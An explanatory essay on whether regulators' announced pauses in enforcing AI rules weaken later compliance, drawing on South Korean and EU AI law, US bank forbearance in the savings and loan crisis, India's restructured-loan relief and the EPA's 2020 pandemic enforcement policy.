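# Does announced non-enforcement of AI safety rules erode later compliance?

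## What announced non-enforcement is and how it could affect later compliance

Announced non-enforcement is a public statement by an authority that it will temporarily not investigate or punish breaches of an existing legal duty. Bank supervisors and environmental agencies have given this kind of relief, and governments now give it to companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). South Korea is a current example. Its AI Basic Act, which requires companies, among other things, to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the ministry in charge generally defers fact-finding investigations and fines for at least one year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. A company that omits the notice is breaking the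 law but will probably face no penalty for now.

Authorities usually defend such relief on the practical ground that the guidance or technical standards firms need are not ready as the legal deadline approaches. Critics answer that a firm which sees one deadline pass without consequence will doubt the next one. The dispute is about later compliance, meaning how far firms meet a duty after the relief has ended. Firms can be expected to relax while nobody is checking, but it is much less obvious whether they are ready when the checking begins and whether they believe the next date the authority gives them.

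### Kinds of relief

Several arrangements have similar names but differ in whether the duty remains binding during the relief and whether the authority forgives past breaches.

| Form of relief | Does the duty bind during the relief? | Does the authority forgive past breaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Yes | It depends on the law or announcement that sets the period |
| Announced non-enforcement | Yes | No; the authority only holds back for a time |
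| Postponement | No, not until the new date | There is nothing to forgive |
| Soft launch | Yes | No, though early breaches draw advice or a warning |
| Forbearance | Yes, on paper | No; the bank still falls short of the rule |
| Amnesty | Yes | Yes, in whole or part, in return for disclosure or payment |

A grace period is a time when a duty applies but penalties do not. Sometimes the law itself provides for it, as the European Union's AI Act did for its duties on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), an article on a Korean technology site, reported that the Union's powers to enforce those duties and impose sanctions began in August 2026. In other cases, as in South Korea, the authority announces the grace period after the law has passed, which makes it a form of announced non-enforcement.

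A postponement changes the law so that the duty begins later, and until then a firm has nothing to breach. The European Union has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of regulated products. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*.

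In a soft launch, the authority enforces the rule but relies at first on guidance, dialogue and warnings instead of penalties. Forbearance is the banking term for a supervisor's decision not to apply a rule, such as a capital requirement, to banks that do not meet it. In an amnesty, the authority offers for a limited time to forgive some or all of the penalties for past breaches, while the duty itself stays in force.

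Officials do not always keep to these distinctions. In 2025 the US Department of Justice wrote to Google about a law against hosting the video app TikTok and described a further 75 days without enforcement as an "extension", although Congress had not changed the law's effective date. A firm that mistakes non-enforcement for a postponement will think it is acting lawfully when it is not.

### What a promise not to enforce leaves open

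The TikTok case shows how large the remaining exposure can be. The statute barred American app stores and cloud companies from distributing or hosting the app while its Chinese owner kept it, with a penalty of $5,000 per user. It took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later renewed the order. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could in principle reach about $850 billion. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, pointed out that the statute already allowed the president to grant one 90-day extension if he certified to Congress that a binding sale was under way. No such sale was under way, and the companies received only a promise of non-enforcement.

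A later government can disown such a promise. The limitation period for the TikTok penalties is five years, longer than a presidential term, and American courts seldom let a defendant rely on an assurance that officials would not prosecute. *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (Price, 2017) traces this to the separation of powers. Officials may ignore past violations but may not excuse future ones, because they could then cancel a statute by promising not to enforce it. Courts make a narrow exception where officials told someone that the conduct was lawful. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), for instance, the Supreme Court protected demonstrators whom the police had allowed to protest in a place where state law forbade it. Rozenshtein doubts that large companies could use this defence, since judges also ask whether the reliance was reasonable and such companies have lawyers who can read the statute.

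Among other extensions of the protection, Price argues that if a firm hands over information because of a promise not to enforce, the government should not be able to use that information against it later. This matters for relief that invites firms to report their own shortcomings. Take Care's *When due process reliance defenses may bar enforcement* makes the same case for businesses that reported to state authorities under a federal non-enforcement policy on marijuana. Both are proposals about what courts should do, so a firm deciding today whether to disclose a gap in its safety testing could not count on them.

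Other regulators are free to act as well. When the US Environmental Protection Agency relaxed enforcement of routine monitoring duties in 2020, states could generally still enforce their own equivalent rules, and the policy did not waive criminal liability for knowing violations that a firm could have avoided (Congressional Research Service, *COVID-19*, 2020). A regulator's promise also does not bind injured people if the statute gives them their own right to sue, so the promise removes more of the risk when only the government can bring a case. In *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (2025), Rozenshtein thought the courts were unlikely to force enforcement because private plaintiffs generally cannot demand the prosecution of someone else.

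Firms still act on these promises. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores in February 2025 after the attorney general wrote to them. Akamai, which delivers internet content, resumed its service to TikTok even earlier, and then told investors that "there is no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability". Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* attributes these decisions to the companies' confidence that the current administration would not prosecute. On that reading, the legal weakness of a promise does little to limit its effect on behaviour, because firms respond to how likely they think punishment is.

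### Two accounts of the effect

The standard model of that calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders may have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Raising either the probability or size of punishment should therefore reduce offences. Becker also reports a common belief among people with judicial experience that changing the probability has the larger effect. Announced non-enforcement leaves the size of the penalty unchanged but temporarily pushes its probability close to zero. This explains behaviour during the relief, but there are two rival accounts of what happens afterwards, which concern different parts of the calculation.

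In the capacity account, relief makes compliance easier by giving firms time to hire staff and document their systems, while the authority publishes guidance and standards bodies finish their work. Some evidence on AI companies fits this account. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found many reports that organisations change their behaviour in anticipation of regulation, before anyone enforces it. It also warned that rules which ignore firms' capacity may produce documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing in practice. Rushing firms to meet a deadline can therefore lead to poor compliance. But relief could also discourage preparation, because a firm prepares for enforcement only if it expects enforcement to come.

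In the credibility account, relief damages that expectation. A deadline's credibility is the probability that firms assign to its being kept and enforced. When firms learn that deadlines move, they lower that probability and put off spending money to meet them.

The two accounts predict different behavior even before the relief ends. Under the capacity account, firms should spend steadily on preparation throughout the relief, and compliance should rise even though no one is punishing breaches. Most firms should be ready when the relief ends, and few should ask for more time. Under the credibility account, spending should stall during the relief, and requests for another extension should multiply as the end approaches. Compliance should then jump only after the authority has punished someone.

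The capacity and credibility accounts differ more clearly on what should happen at the next deadline. On the capacity account, firms that received relief should meet it at least as well as other firms, because they now have the staff and systems. On the credibility account, they should do worse than other firms and also comply less with unrelated duties under the same authority, because they have learned about the authority rather than the particular rule.

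### A worked example

Suppose that preparing on time costs a firm 2 million. If the firm is unprepared and the authority enforces the deadline, the fines, hurried repairs and lost sales total 5 million. If the authority postpones the deadline, being unprepared costs nothing. Let *q* be the firm's estimate of the chance that the authority enforces on time. The expected cost of waiting is then 5*q* million, so the firm prepares only if 5*q* is greater than 2, which means *q* is above 0.4.

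A simple assumption is that the firm estimates *q* as the share of the authority's set deadlines that it has kept, counting only those the firm has experience of.

| The firm's experience | *q* now | *q* after one more slip | Does the firm still prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deadlines kept, 1 missed | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 deadline kept, 1 missed | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | No |

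The same missed deadline reverses the firm's decision in one case but not in the other. An authority that had kept four deadlines and missed one would have to miss six more in a row before *q* fell below 0.4. Most AI regulators are new, so a single missed deadline harms them more than it would harm an authority with a longer record of keeping deadlines.

A grace period that the legislature writes into the law from the start need not count as a slip. Firms know when penalties are due to begin, and if penalties do begin then, the authority has kept a deadline and *q* rises. Relief that an authority announces shortly before that date lowers *q*, even if the grace period is just as long.

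The same calculation can include the capacity account. Suppose guidance published during the relief cuts the cost of preparing from 2 million to 1.5 million. The threshold falls to 1.5/5, or 0.3, so the firm whose *q* has dropped to 0.33 prepares after all. Both accounts can therefore be true at once, and the outcome depends on whether relief reduces the cost of complying more than it reduces the fear of enforcement. Relief without new guidance or finished standards is the worst case, because it lowers *q* and may not lower the cost.

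Real firms are unlikely to count this mechanically. They will weigh a recent slip more heavily than an old one, consider who is in government, and treat a delay during a pandemic differently from one after lobbying. A regulator with no record has no ratio, so firms must judge it by the conduct of other authorities. The counting rule also makes recovery look easy, because one kept deadline would lift the firm in the second row from 0.33 back to 0.50. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a mathematical model of compliance in the pharmaceutical industry, suggests that recovery is harder. Its firms gradually adopt whichever practice pays better, and once an industry has nearly abandoned compliance, the return is slow. Restoring compliance within a given period therefore takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from data on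 firms, though the paper suggests that the same dynamic may apply to AI regulation.

### Why enforcement becomes harder when firms wait

*q* depends on what other firms do as well as on the past. An authority that finds most of an industry unprepared has a strong reason to delay, because enforcing would mean hundreds of cases, products withdrawn from sale and complaints to ministers.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it was best to announce but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and nobody would if the government could be relied on never to build dams and levees. But everyone knows that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so people build there and the government ends up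 building the levees.

Their general argument uses two periods. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the decisions of firms now and later, *π*₂ the authority's later decision, and *S* the benefit to society. Firms look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on the *π*₂ that they expect. Write *X*₁ and *X*₂ for the functions that describe how firms decide. An authority that chooses afresh in the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and picks the *π*₂ for which

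(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

No small change in *π*₂ would then improve matters from that point on. The best policy over both periods has to meet a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of expected policy on what firms did earlier. For a deadline, it is the preparation firms do because they expect enforcement. An authority that decides on the day of the deadline whether to enforce leaves this term out, because by then firms have either prepared or not.

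The problem can arise even when the regulator is neither weak nor captured. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two economists received the Nobel prize, stresses that it arises even if the government shares the public's aims and faces no unforeseen shocks. A delay caused by a real surprise therefore differs from one caused by firms' predictable failure to prepare, although a firm watching from outside may struggle to tell them apart.

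In the worked example, suppose that the authority will enforce only if at least half of the industry is ready. A firm will put *q* near 1 and prepare if it expects most of its rivals to prepare, but will put *q* near 0 and wait if it expects most of them to wait. Either belief is self-fulfilling if enough firms hold it. Each firm that waits makes waiting safer for the rest, and a firm that prepared before a slip has spent 2 million that its competitors kept. An announcement of relief can shift an industry from preparing to waiting because every firm learns at the same time that the others have less reason to hurry.

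The argument is weaker for an authority that expects to set many more deadlines, because it has a reputation to protect and so a reason to enforce even when enforcement hurts. Enforcing on the original date is also not always the better policy. If the standards that define compliance do not exist yet, punishing firms for missing them achieves little, and under the capacity account waiting would be better.

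### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The best evidence on whether relief erodes later compliance would be compliance with the same duty after the relief ends, and then compliance with a different duty under the same authority. The second test helps isolate the effect of doubt about the authority, because that doubt carries over in full to an unrelated rule, whereas preparation for the first rule helps only a little. A rise in compliance after relief ends does not rule out erosion, since compliance might have risen faster without the relief. If many unprepared firms rush to comply at the end, the cause may be late guidance rather than lost credibility.

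Both measurements require a comparison with firms that received no relief. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in a group affected by a policy and subtracts the change in a similar, unaffected group. In an invented example, the share of firms with relief that meet a duty rises from 30 per cent beforehand to 50 per cent after the relief has ended. Among similar firms without relief, the share rises from 35 to 65 per cent. The changes are 20 and 30 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the relief is a 10-point reduction in compliance, even though compliance rose in both groups.

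This estimate depends on two assumptions, described in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025). Parallel trends means that the two groups would have changed by the same average amount if neither had received the policy, or E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰). Here Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the before and after outcomes in the absence of the policy, and A indicates who received it. No anticipation means that the policy has not yet affected anyone at the first measurement.

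Announced relief makes both assumptions harder to defend. Authorities tend to grant it where firms are behind, and those firms may have been on a different path anyway. Whether parallel trends is believable depends on how groups come to receive a policy, and *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) derives the exact conditions. Researchers commonly check whether the groups moved together before the policy, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, cautions that this check may lack the statistical power to detect a difference that matters. One alternative it describes is to assume that any divergence after the policy is no larger than the largest one before it, and to report the range of effects compatible with that assumption.

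Anticipation is the more awkward problem for studies of announced non-enforcement. Rumours of relief usually circulate before the announcement, often because firms have asked for it. If firms stop preparing when they hear the rumours, compliance measured just before the announcement will already be too low, and the study will understate the harm. Measurement should therefore start before the lobbying did. National AI laws are also hard to study because relief normally reaches every firm in the country on the same day. That leaves no unaffected domestic firms to compare against, and a comparison with firms abroad brings in every other difference between the two countries.

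## Bank forbearance in the United States and India

In most recent banking crises, supervisors have let banks stay open with less capital than the rules require. Economists have tracked what banks did during and after the relief in two of these episodes, the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and India's response to the 2008 global financial crisis. Authorities in both countries made the relief public, so it resembles announced non-enforcement more than the quiet leniency a supervisor may show a single bank.

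### How a relaxed rule makes a weak bank look sound

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other creditors. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, and depositors are safe as long as the capital lasts. Supervisors therefore require a minimum amount of capital, usually set as a percentage of assets. A loan-loss provision is money a bank sets aside to cover losses it expects on its loans. Each provision reduces the bank's reported profit and therefore its capital.

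The size of the provision depends on how the bank classifies the loan. In 2008, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and banking regulator, required a provision of 0.25 to 1 per cent for a "standard" loan. A loan with missed payments became "sub-standard" and needed 10 per cent. After a year it became "doubtful" and needed 20 per cent, then 30 per cent after two years and 100 per cent after four.

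Take an invented bank with loans of 1,000, deposits of 950 and capital of 50. Borrowers who owe 200 stop paying.

| Classification of the unpaid loans | Provision | Capital left | Capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1%) | 2 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Sub-standard (10%) | 20 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Doubtful, second year (20%) | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Doubtful, third and fourth years (30%) | 60 | −10 | The bank is insolvent |

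The borrowers are equally unable to pay in every row of the table. If the supervisor lets the bank keep classifying the loans as standard, a bank that would have been insolvent by the third year reports capital of nearly 5 per cent. Lowering the minimum capital requirement also helps a weak bank pass, but readers of its accounts can still see how little capital it has.

Forbearance can be reasonable, because some borrowers are only short of cash and will recover, and closing a bank cuts off credit to customers who have done nothing wrong. But it can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. The owners of a bank with no capital left have nothing more to lose. If they make risky loans with insured deposits, they keep any gains, and the insurance fund pays for the losses.

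### The savings and loan crisis

Thrifts were American lenders that took local deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate home loans. When short-term interest rates reached record levels in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent. Most of the failing institutions were savings and loan associations, whose deposits the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured. In 1980 the FSLIC had $6 billion and 34 employees, according to the New York Fed staff report *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte 2017). Dealing with all its insolvent institutions would have cost more than $25 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured commercial banks and a smaller group of thrifts called savings banks, had $11 billion, about as much as it needed, and more than 3,500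 employees.

The FSLIC could not afford to enforce its own rules, an extreme case of the time inconsistency described earlier. In January 1982 the regulator lowered the capital minimum to 3 per cent of assets, from an earlier 5 per cent. The Garn-St Germain Act, passed the same year, allowed supervisors to disregard shortfalls and to issue "net worth certificates", which counted as capital although nobody had paid in any money. A new thrift could open with capital of only 0.15 per cent of its assets and had 20 years to reach the minimum. Congress also let thrifts make more kinds of investment, while budget cuts reduced the number of supervisors.

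The relief ended in 1989. Congress closed the FSLIC, provided the money to shut failed thrifts and cancelled the forbearance agreements still in force.

Hundtofte compared the economies of states with a lot of forbearance with those of states where supervisors closed distressed institutions promptly. For each year from 1984 to 1988, he calculated the share of a state's banking assets held by institutions that were below the capital minimum but that supervisors had left open, then added up the five shares. The average state's total was 0.79, which is an average of about 16 per cent of its banking assets a year.

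A simple comparison of states could mislead, because supervisors may have been more lenient where they expected a recovery or where the local economy was already in trouble. Hundtofte therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that changed how much forbearance a state received but should have no other connection with how its economy performed during the crisis. One was whether the state had historically chartered savings banks. Such banks spread from Philadelphia after 1816 and reached only 19 states, for reasons historians have not settled. States that had them relied more on the well-funded FDIC and so tended to receive less forbearance.

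The other instrument used the regulator's twelve regional districts for supervising savings and loans. Some district offices were consistently slower than others to close institutions. Hundtofte used the average forbearance in the rest of a state's district to predict forbearance in that state. He also let growth follow a different path in each broad region, so that the estimates would not simply reflect, say, a boom in the Southwest.

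Forbearance had no consistent effect on output growth while the relief lasted, but it fed a property boom. After 1989, output grew about one percentage point a year more slowly in a state with one standard deviation more forbearance, when average growth over the whole period was 3 per cent. For house prices, Hundtofte compared states at the 25th and 75th percentiles of forbearance. In the state with more forbearance, annual house price growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher during the relief, and after 1989 it dropped by about 4.5 points relative to the other state.

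The loans behind the boom were mostly for property. An increase of one standard deviation in forbearance raised the share of bank assets in high-risk property loans by about 15 percentage points, from almost nothing before the crisis. Banks made these loans even as vacancy rates rose. Hundtofte found no strong link between forbearance and the cost of bank failures that led to criminal prosecutions, so the evidence for outright crime is weaker than popular accounts of the crisis suggest.

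These estimates rest on only 50 states, but they held up when Hundtofte compared counties on either side of state borders. A more serious worry is that savings and loans gained wider lending powers at the same time as the relief, and states without savings banks had more savings and loans. The comparison between districts reduces this worry, because savings and loans in every district worked under the same federal law. It gives a similar estimate of the slowdown after 1989.

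Hundtofte's results also show that forbearance can look better when its effects are measured over a short period. Earlier comparisons of crises in different countries had found a weakly positive relationship between forbearance and growth during the crisis. His results agree with that finding when limited to the first five years after the interest rate shock. A study of AI rules could likewise make non-enforcement look better than it is if it stopped measuring on the day the relief ended.

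### Prompt corrective action

After the crisis, Congress gave supervisors less freedom to wait. The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls to specified levels. An undercapitalised bank may not pay dividends or take brokered deposits (large sums that intermediaries place with banks for savers), and it must have a plan to restore its capital. If its position worsens, the supervisor is supposed to take it over while it still has some capital, before its owners have a reason to gamble.

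The best evidence on whether the reform worked is *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), which follows American commercial banks through two crises. Before the 1991 act, distressed banks raised their ratio of capital to assets by between 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points more than other banks over the following year. After the act, the difference was more than 50 per cent larger. Banks seem to have believed the threat and responded quickly.

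The improvement did not last. Between 2005 and 2014, with the same law in force, distressed banks rebuilt their capital more slowly than they had just after 1991, and Ben-David and colleagues do not know why. They also warn that the law may not explain all of the earlier improvement, because regulation tends to change when conditions change. For example, American banks became subject to the international Basel capital standards during the earlier period.

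One weakness of capital triggers is that they depend on banks reporting their losses. In *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, Gallemore (2022) found that, among American commercial banks in the crisis of 2007–09, those slow to recognise expected loan losses were less likely to face severe enforcement action or closure. His further tests suggest that supervisors used the unclear accounts to practise forbearance. If so, the 1991 reform moved some of the leniency to an earlier stage, when a bank decides how much it has lost.

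Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Supervising Failing Banks*, which examines the role of supervisors. Supervisors foresee most failures and usually close banks based on their recorded capital, which supervisors also influence by requiring troubled banks to recognise losses. Where supervision was stricter during the global financial crisis, banks recognised more losses, closures were more likely and faster, and the insurance fund paid less per failure. However, stricter supervision could also reduce lending.

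### India's relief on restructured loans

India's relief directly changed how loans were classified. In August 2008 the Reserve Bank announced a "special regulatory treatment" for borrowers hurt by the global financial crisis. Normally, a missed payment moved a loan into the sub-standard class, which required a 10 per cent provision. Under the special treatment, a lender could restructure the loan, for instance by giving the borrower longer to repay, and keep it in the standard class. The lender only had to say that the borrower was temporarily short of cash.

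The Reserve Bank set no test for separating borrowers who could eventually repay from those who never would. It left that decision to the banks, which saved money each time they judged a borrower able to repay. The government also had an interest in leniency, because it owned banks that held about 70 per cent of the sector's assets and would have had to put in new capital if they had admitted their losses. The share of loans that banks officially reported as bad stayed low, but by 2013 restructured loans made up nearly 70 per cent of all troubled loans at government-owned banks and about half at private ones.

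In *The Unholy Trinity*, Chari, Jain and Kulkarni (2022) matched 8,331 Indian firms with their main lenders from 2006 to 2016. They used company accounts because Indian law forbids banks to name their borrowers but allows companies to name their banks. They looked for "zombie" firms, weak companies that survive on cheap credit. Under their main definition, a zombie was a firm that borrowed at less than the rate banks offered their best customers and had debts of more than 15 per cent of its assets.

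Relative to lending to healthy firms, lending to zombie firms fell by about 21 per cent at private banks after 2008 and rose by nearly 6 per cent at government-owned banks. The gap was 26 percentage points, or 28 after further controls. These estimates come from an extended form of difference-in-differences, with private banks as the comparison group.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The standard error on the larger estimate is about 13 points, so anything from roughly 3 to 53 points would fit the data. The definition of a zombie is also broad, covering more than 40 per cent of borrowers at a typical bank. When the definition also required a firm's earnings to be less than twice its interest bill, the increase was 8 per cent.

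*The Unholy Trinity* (Chari, Jain and Kulkarni, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, compared banks that already had many bad loans in 2007 with healthier ones. At the stressed banks, credit did not increase significantly for firms that were short of cash but otherwise sound, the group for whom the Reserve Bank had designed the relief. Firms that were both short of cash and heavily indebted increased their borrowing by 25 per cent. Heavy debt is only a rough proxy for insolvency, but the money did not go mainly to the firms the policy was meant to help.

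Weak firms may simply have asked for more help. To check this, the 2021 version compared how stressed and healthy banks treated the same company in the same year. Stressed banks restructured 56 per cent more of its debt, which suggests that the banks' own incentives mattered. That figure again uses the narrower definition, and the estimates with other definitions were too imprecise to be conclusive. Foreign banks showed no comparable change in lending, as expected if they relied on their parent companies for capital and had less to gain from the Indian rules.

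Forbearance also hurt healthy companies. Lending to healthy firms fell by about 17 percentage points more at a bank where zombies made up 58 per cent of borrowers than at one where they made up 42 per cent. Healthy firms also became more likely to start borrowing from private banks, which left the government-owned banks with the weaker customers.

### What happened when the Indian relief ended

In May 2013 the Reserve Bank announced that the relief would end on 1 April 2015, which gave banks nearly two years to recognise their losses gradually. Chari and colleagues found no significant reversal in lending between 2014 and 2016. Government-owned banks kept lending to the same weak firms.

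The 2021 version adds a finding that comes close to measuring later compliance. As the relief ended and the rule began to penalise restructuring, stressed banks restructured fewer loans, but their total lending to zombies did not fall. They probably replaced restructuring with new low-rate loans, which the borrowers used to repay the old ones.

The evidence that zombie lending persisted after the relief ended is limited, because the data stop in March 2016, only a year later. Banks could still legally use the special treatment for much of the "withdrawal" period. The lack of a significant reversal may also reflect estimates too imprecise to detect a modest fall in zombie lending.

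The full extent of India's bad loans emerged after the Reserve Bank, under its governor Raghuram Rajan, began an asset quality review in 2015 that led banks to classify many restructured loans as bad. Restructured loans began to fall as a share of all lending only after the review. Bad loans reached almost 10 per cent of the total by 2016 and 11 per cent by 2018. India had gone from the lowest share of bad loans among the G20 countries before the crisis to the highest. Some of these loans dated from a lending boom in the mid-2000s, especially in infrastructure, so forbearance did not cause all of the losses, but it did allow them to build up unseen.

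If the credibility account is right, banks should have delayed recognising losses until they were sure the Reserve Bank would end forbearance. The timing fits this account, since the announced end date had a limited effect on its own and the larger change came with an inspection. But the capacity account could also explain some of the delay, because government-owned banks may not have had enough capital to recognise their losses sooner.

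### Do distressed banks really gamble?

Both cases seem to support the standard warning about moral hazard, yet the study that tests it most directly for American banks points the other way. Ben-David and colleagues used the quarterly reports of all American commercial banks for 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures, the ratio of capital to assets and the Z-score:

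Z = (R + E) / σ,

where R is the average return on assets over four quarters, E is capital as a share of assets and σ is the standard deviation of the return. A bank that breaks even, has capital of 5 per cent and typically sees its return vary by half a percentage point has a Z-score of 10. It would take a loss ten times its usual variation to wipe out its capital. Banks that met both conditions were far more likely to fail within three years than the average bank.

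On average, these banks borrowed less and took smaller risks, the opposite of what would be expected if they were gambling. Outside the crisis years, their capital ratio rose by about 0.8 percentage points within a year, a large change for banks whose average ratio was 4.3 per cent in the first period and 5.7 per cent in the second. In the first period, they cut loans by about 9 per cent and staff by about 7 per cent, and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. Their Z-scores rose and their lending to their own executives fell.

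Survivorship bias could produce this result, because banks that gambled and failed would drop out of the data. But banks that later failed had also been cutting assets and staff. Their capital ratios fell because they lost money faster than they could replace it.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the samples. Ben-David and colleagues studied commercial banks, and their sample generally did not include the savings and loans at the centre of the 1980s forbearance. Commercial banks had an insurer with enough money and staff to close them. Ben-David and colleagues list pressure from regulators among the reasons distressed banks behave cautiously, so their study mostly shows how weak banks behave under supervision. A supervisor who announces relief removes some of that pressure.

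The statistical methods also measure different things. Ben-David and colleagues compared distressed banks with healthier ones and adjusted for lasting differences between states. If forbearance led every bank in a state to take more risk, their comparison would miss most of that effect. Hundtofte's results suggest that this happened. Among banks with the same level of capital, those in a state one standard deviation higher in forbearance had about 2.5 percentage points more of their assets in high-risk loans. One possible explanation is that careful banks had to match the terms of reckless competitors or lose business.

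Hundtofte found that among institutions below the capital minimum, those with somewhat more capital held more high-risk loans than those with the least. This finding also does not support the simplest version of moral hazard. He suggests that the institutions with somewhat more capital may have been gambling to get back above the minimum. This part of his evidence is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Ben-David and colleagues' finding that the weakest banks were not generally the most reckless.

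In India, private banks could use the same relief as government-owned banks, yet they reduced their lending to zombie firms, much as the American study would predict. The damage was concentrated in the government-owned banks, whose owner had a political reason to postpone the cost. Forbearance therefore seems most harmful where the bank's owner also gains from delay, or where the supervisor cannot afford to act.

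The studies are harder to reconcile on hidden risk. Z-scores and capital ratios come from banks' own accounts, and the Indian case shows how wrong such accounts can be. Ben-David and colleagues accept that a bank could take risks their measures do not capture, but they think this was unlikely to be common. Their figures on staff and branches support them, since a bank can disguise a loan's quality more easily than a branch closure. Moral hazard probably explains the behaviour of some distressed banks, but not of the average one.

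### How far the banking evidence applies to AI

These studies measured lending, risk, concealment and the economic damage that followed, but not whether banks that received relief were less likely to meet the next deadline. The closest evidence on later compliance is how Indian banks behaved as the relief ended and how American banks rebuilt their capital after 1991. Neither shows what banks believed about their regulator's future promises.

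Banks also have incentives that AI companies lack. Deposit insurance lets an insolvent bank keep attracting money, because insured savers have no reason to care whether it fails. An AI company that ignores a safety rule has no such insurance, and its investors can lose what they put in. A bank without capital also has to find new money or shrink, which may be impossible in a crisis, whereas an AI company can usually label its products or document its tests at a manageable cost. Extra time is therefore more likely to help the AI company, as the capacity account predicts.

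Indian banks, however, were able to hide their losses because the condition for relief was vague and the regulator let each bank decide whether it met the condition. This did not depend on deposit insurance, so an AI company that judges for itself whether its system qualifies for relief has the same opportunity. The competitive pressure that Hundtofte describes could also arise among AI companies if those that skip safety work can release products sooner or more cheaply.

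Concealment might last even longer in AI. A bad loan eventually goes unpaid, and the Reserve Bank could find such loans by examining the books. A company that has not tested its model properly may have no comparable record of the omission, and a regulator that has suspended investigations will not look for one.

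## Pauses in environmental enforcement in the United States

American pollution law relies heavily on companies to measure and report their own emissions, much as AI rules often rely on developers to test and document their own systems. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised not to sue thousands of livestock farms for certain air-pollution breaches while it worked out how to estimate their emissions, which it was still doing in January 2026. For 172 days in 2020, it stopped penalising many monitoring lapses because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

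### The pandemic policy of 2020

On 20 March 2020 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, asked President Trump to relax "non-essential" duties such as routine testing and reporting. Six days later Susan Parker Bodine, the EPA's head of enforcement, issued a temporary policy, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine 2020), and backdated it to 13 March. She later told Congress that she had not discussed the decision with anyone outside government.

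The memo treated different duties differently.

| Duty | The EPA's position if the pandemic caused a breach |
|---|---|
| Routine monitoring, sampling, equipment tests, training and reporting | Generally no penalty, if the EPA agreed about the cause and the facility could document it |
| Limits on emissions and discharges | No general relief; the EPA would consider the pandemic case by case, and after an equipment failure only if the facility had promptly told the regulator |
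| Sampling of public drinking water | Suppliers should carry on as normal |
| Preventing and reporting spills and other accidental releases | No relief |
| Federal orders to clean up contaminated sites | Outside the policy |

A facility that could not comply had to limit the harm and return to compliance as soon as possible. It also had to record which duty it had breached and when, how the pandemic had caused the breach, and what it had done in response. It normally had to send these records to the EPA only if the agency asked. EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy* added that a company that cut monitoring to save money in the downturn would not qualify. Facilities therefore judged their own eligibility first, as Indian banks had done with restructured loans, but the EPA at least set a test and could demand proof.

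Under the memo, the EPA would also continue to apply the policy, after it ended, to breaches that had occurred while it was in force. The agency did not plan to make facilities catch up on missed monitoring that was required more often than every three months. If a factory skipped its monthly water sample in April 2020, the data for that month would be lost.

Critics objected most to the message the policy sent. Joel Mintz, a law professor and former EPA enforcement attorney, told the environmental news site Grist that companies and states had understood it as a suspension of enforcement, whether or not the EPA intended that. State agencies later granted more than 3,000 waivers of their own rules, by the Associated Press's count. In a letter to a congressional committee, Bodine (2020) denied that the policy was a licence to break the law. She pointed out that the EPA had started 275 civil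 enforcement actions and opened 87 criminal cases between 16 March and 25 June.

Environmental groups petitioned the EPA to require public notice from every facility that stopped monitoring because of the pandemic. They sued when the agency did not answer, but a federal court ruled that they had not shown any injury from the delay. The EPA therefore never had a full public list of the facilities that relied on its policy, and researchers have had to guess which ones did.

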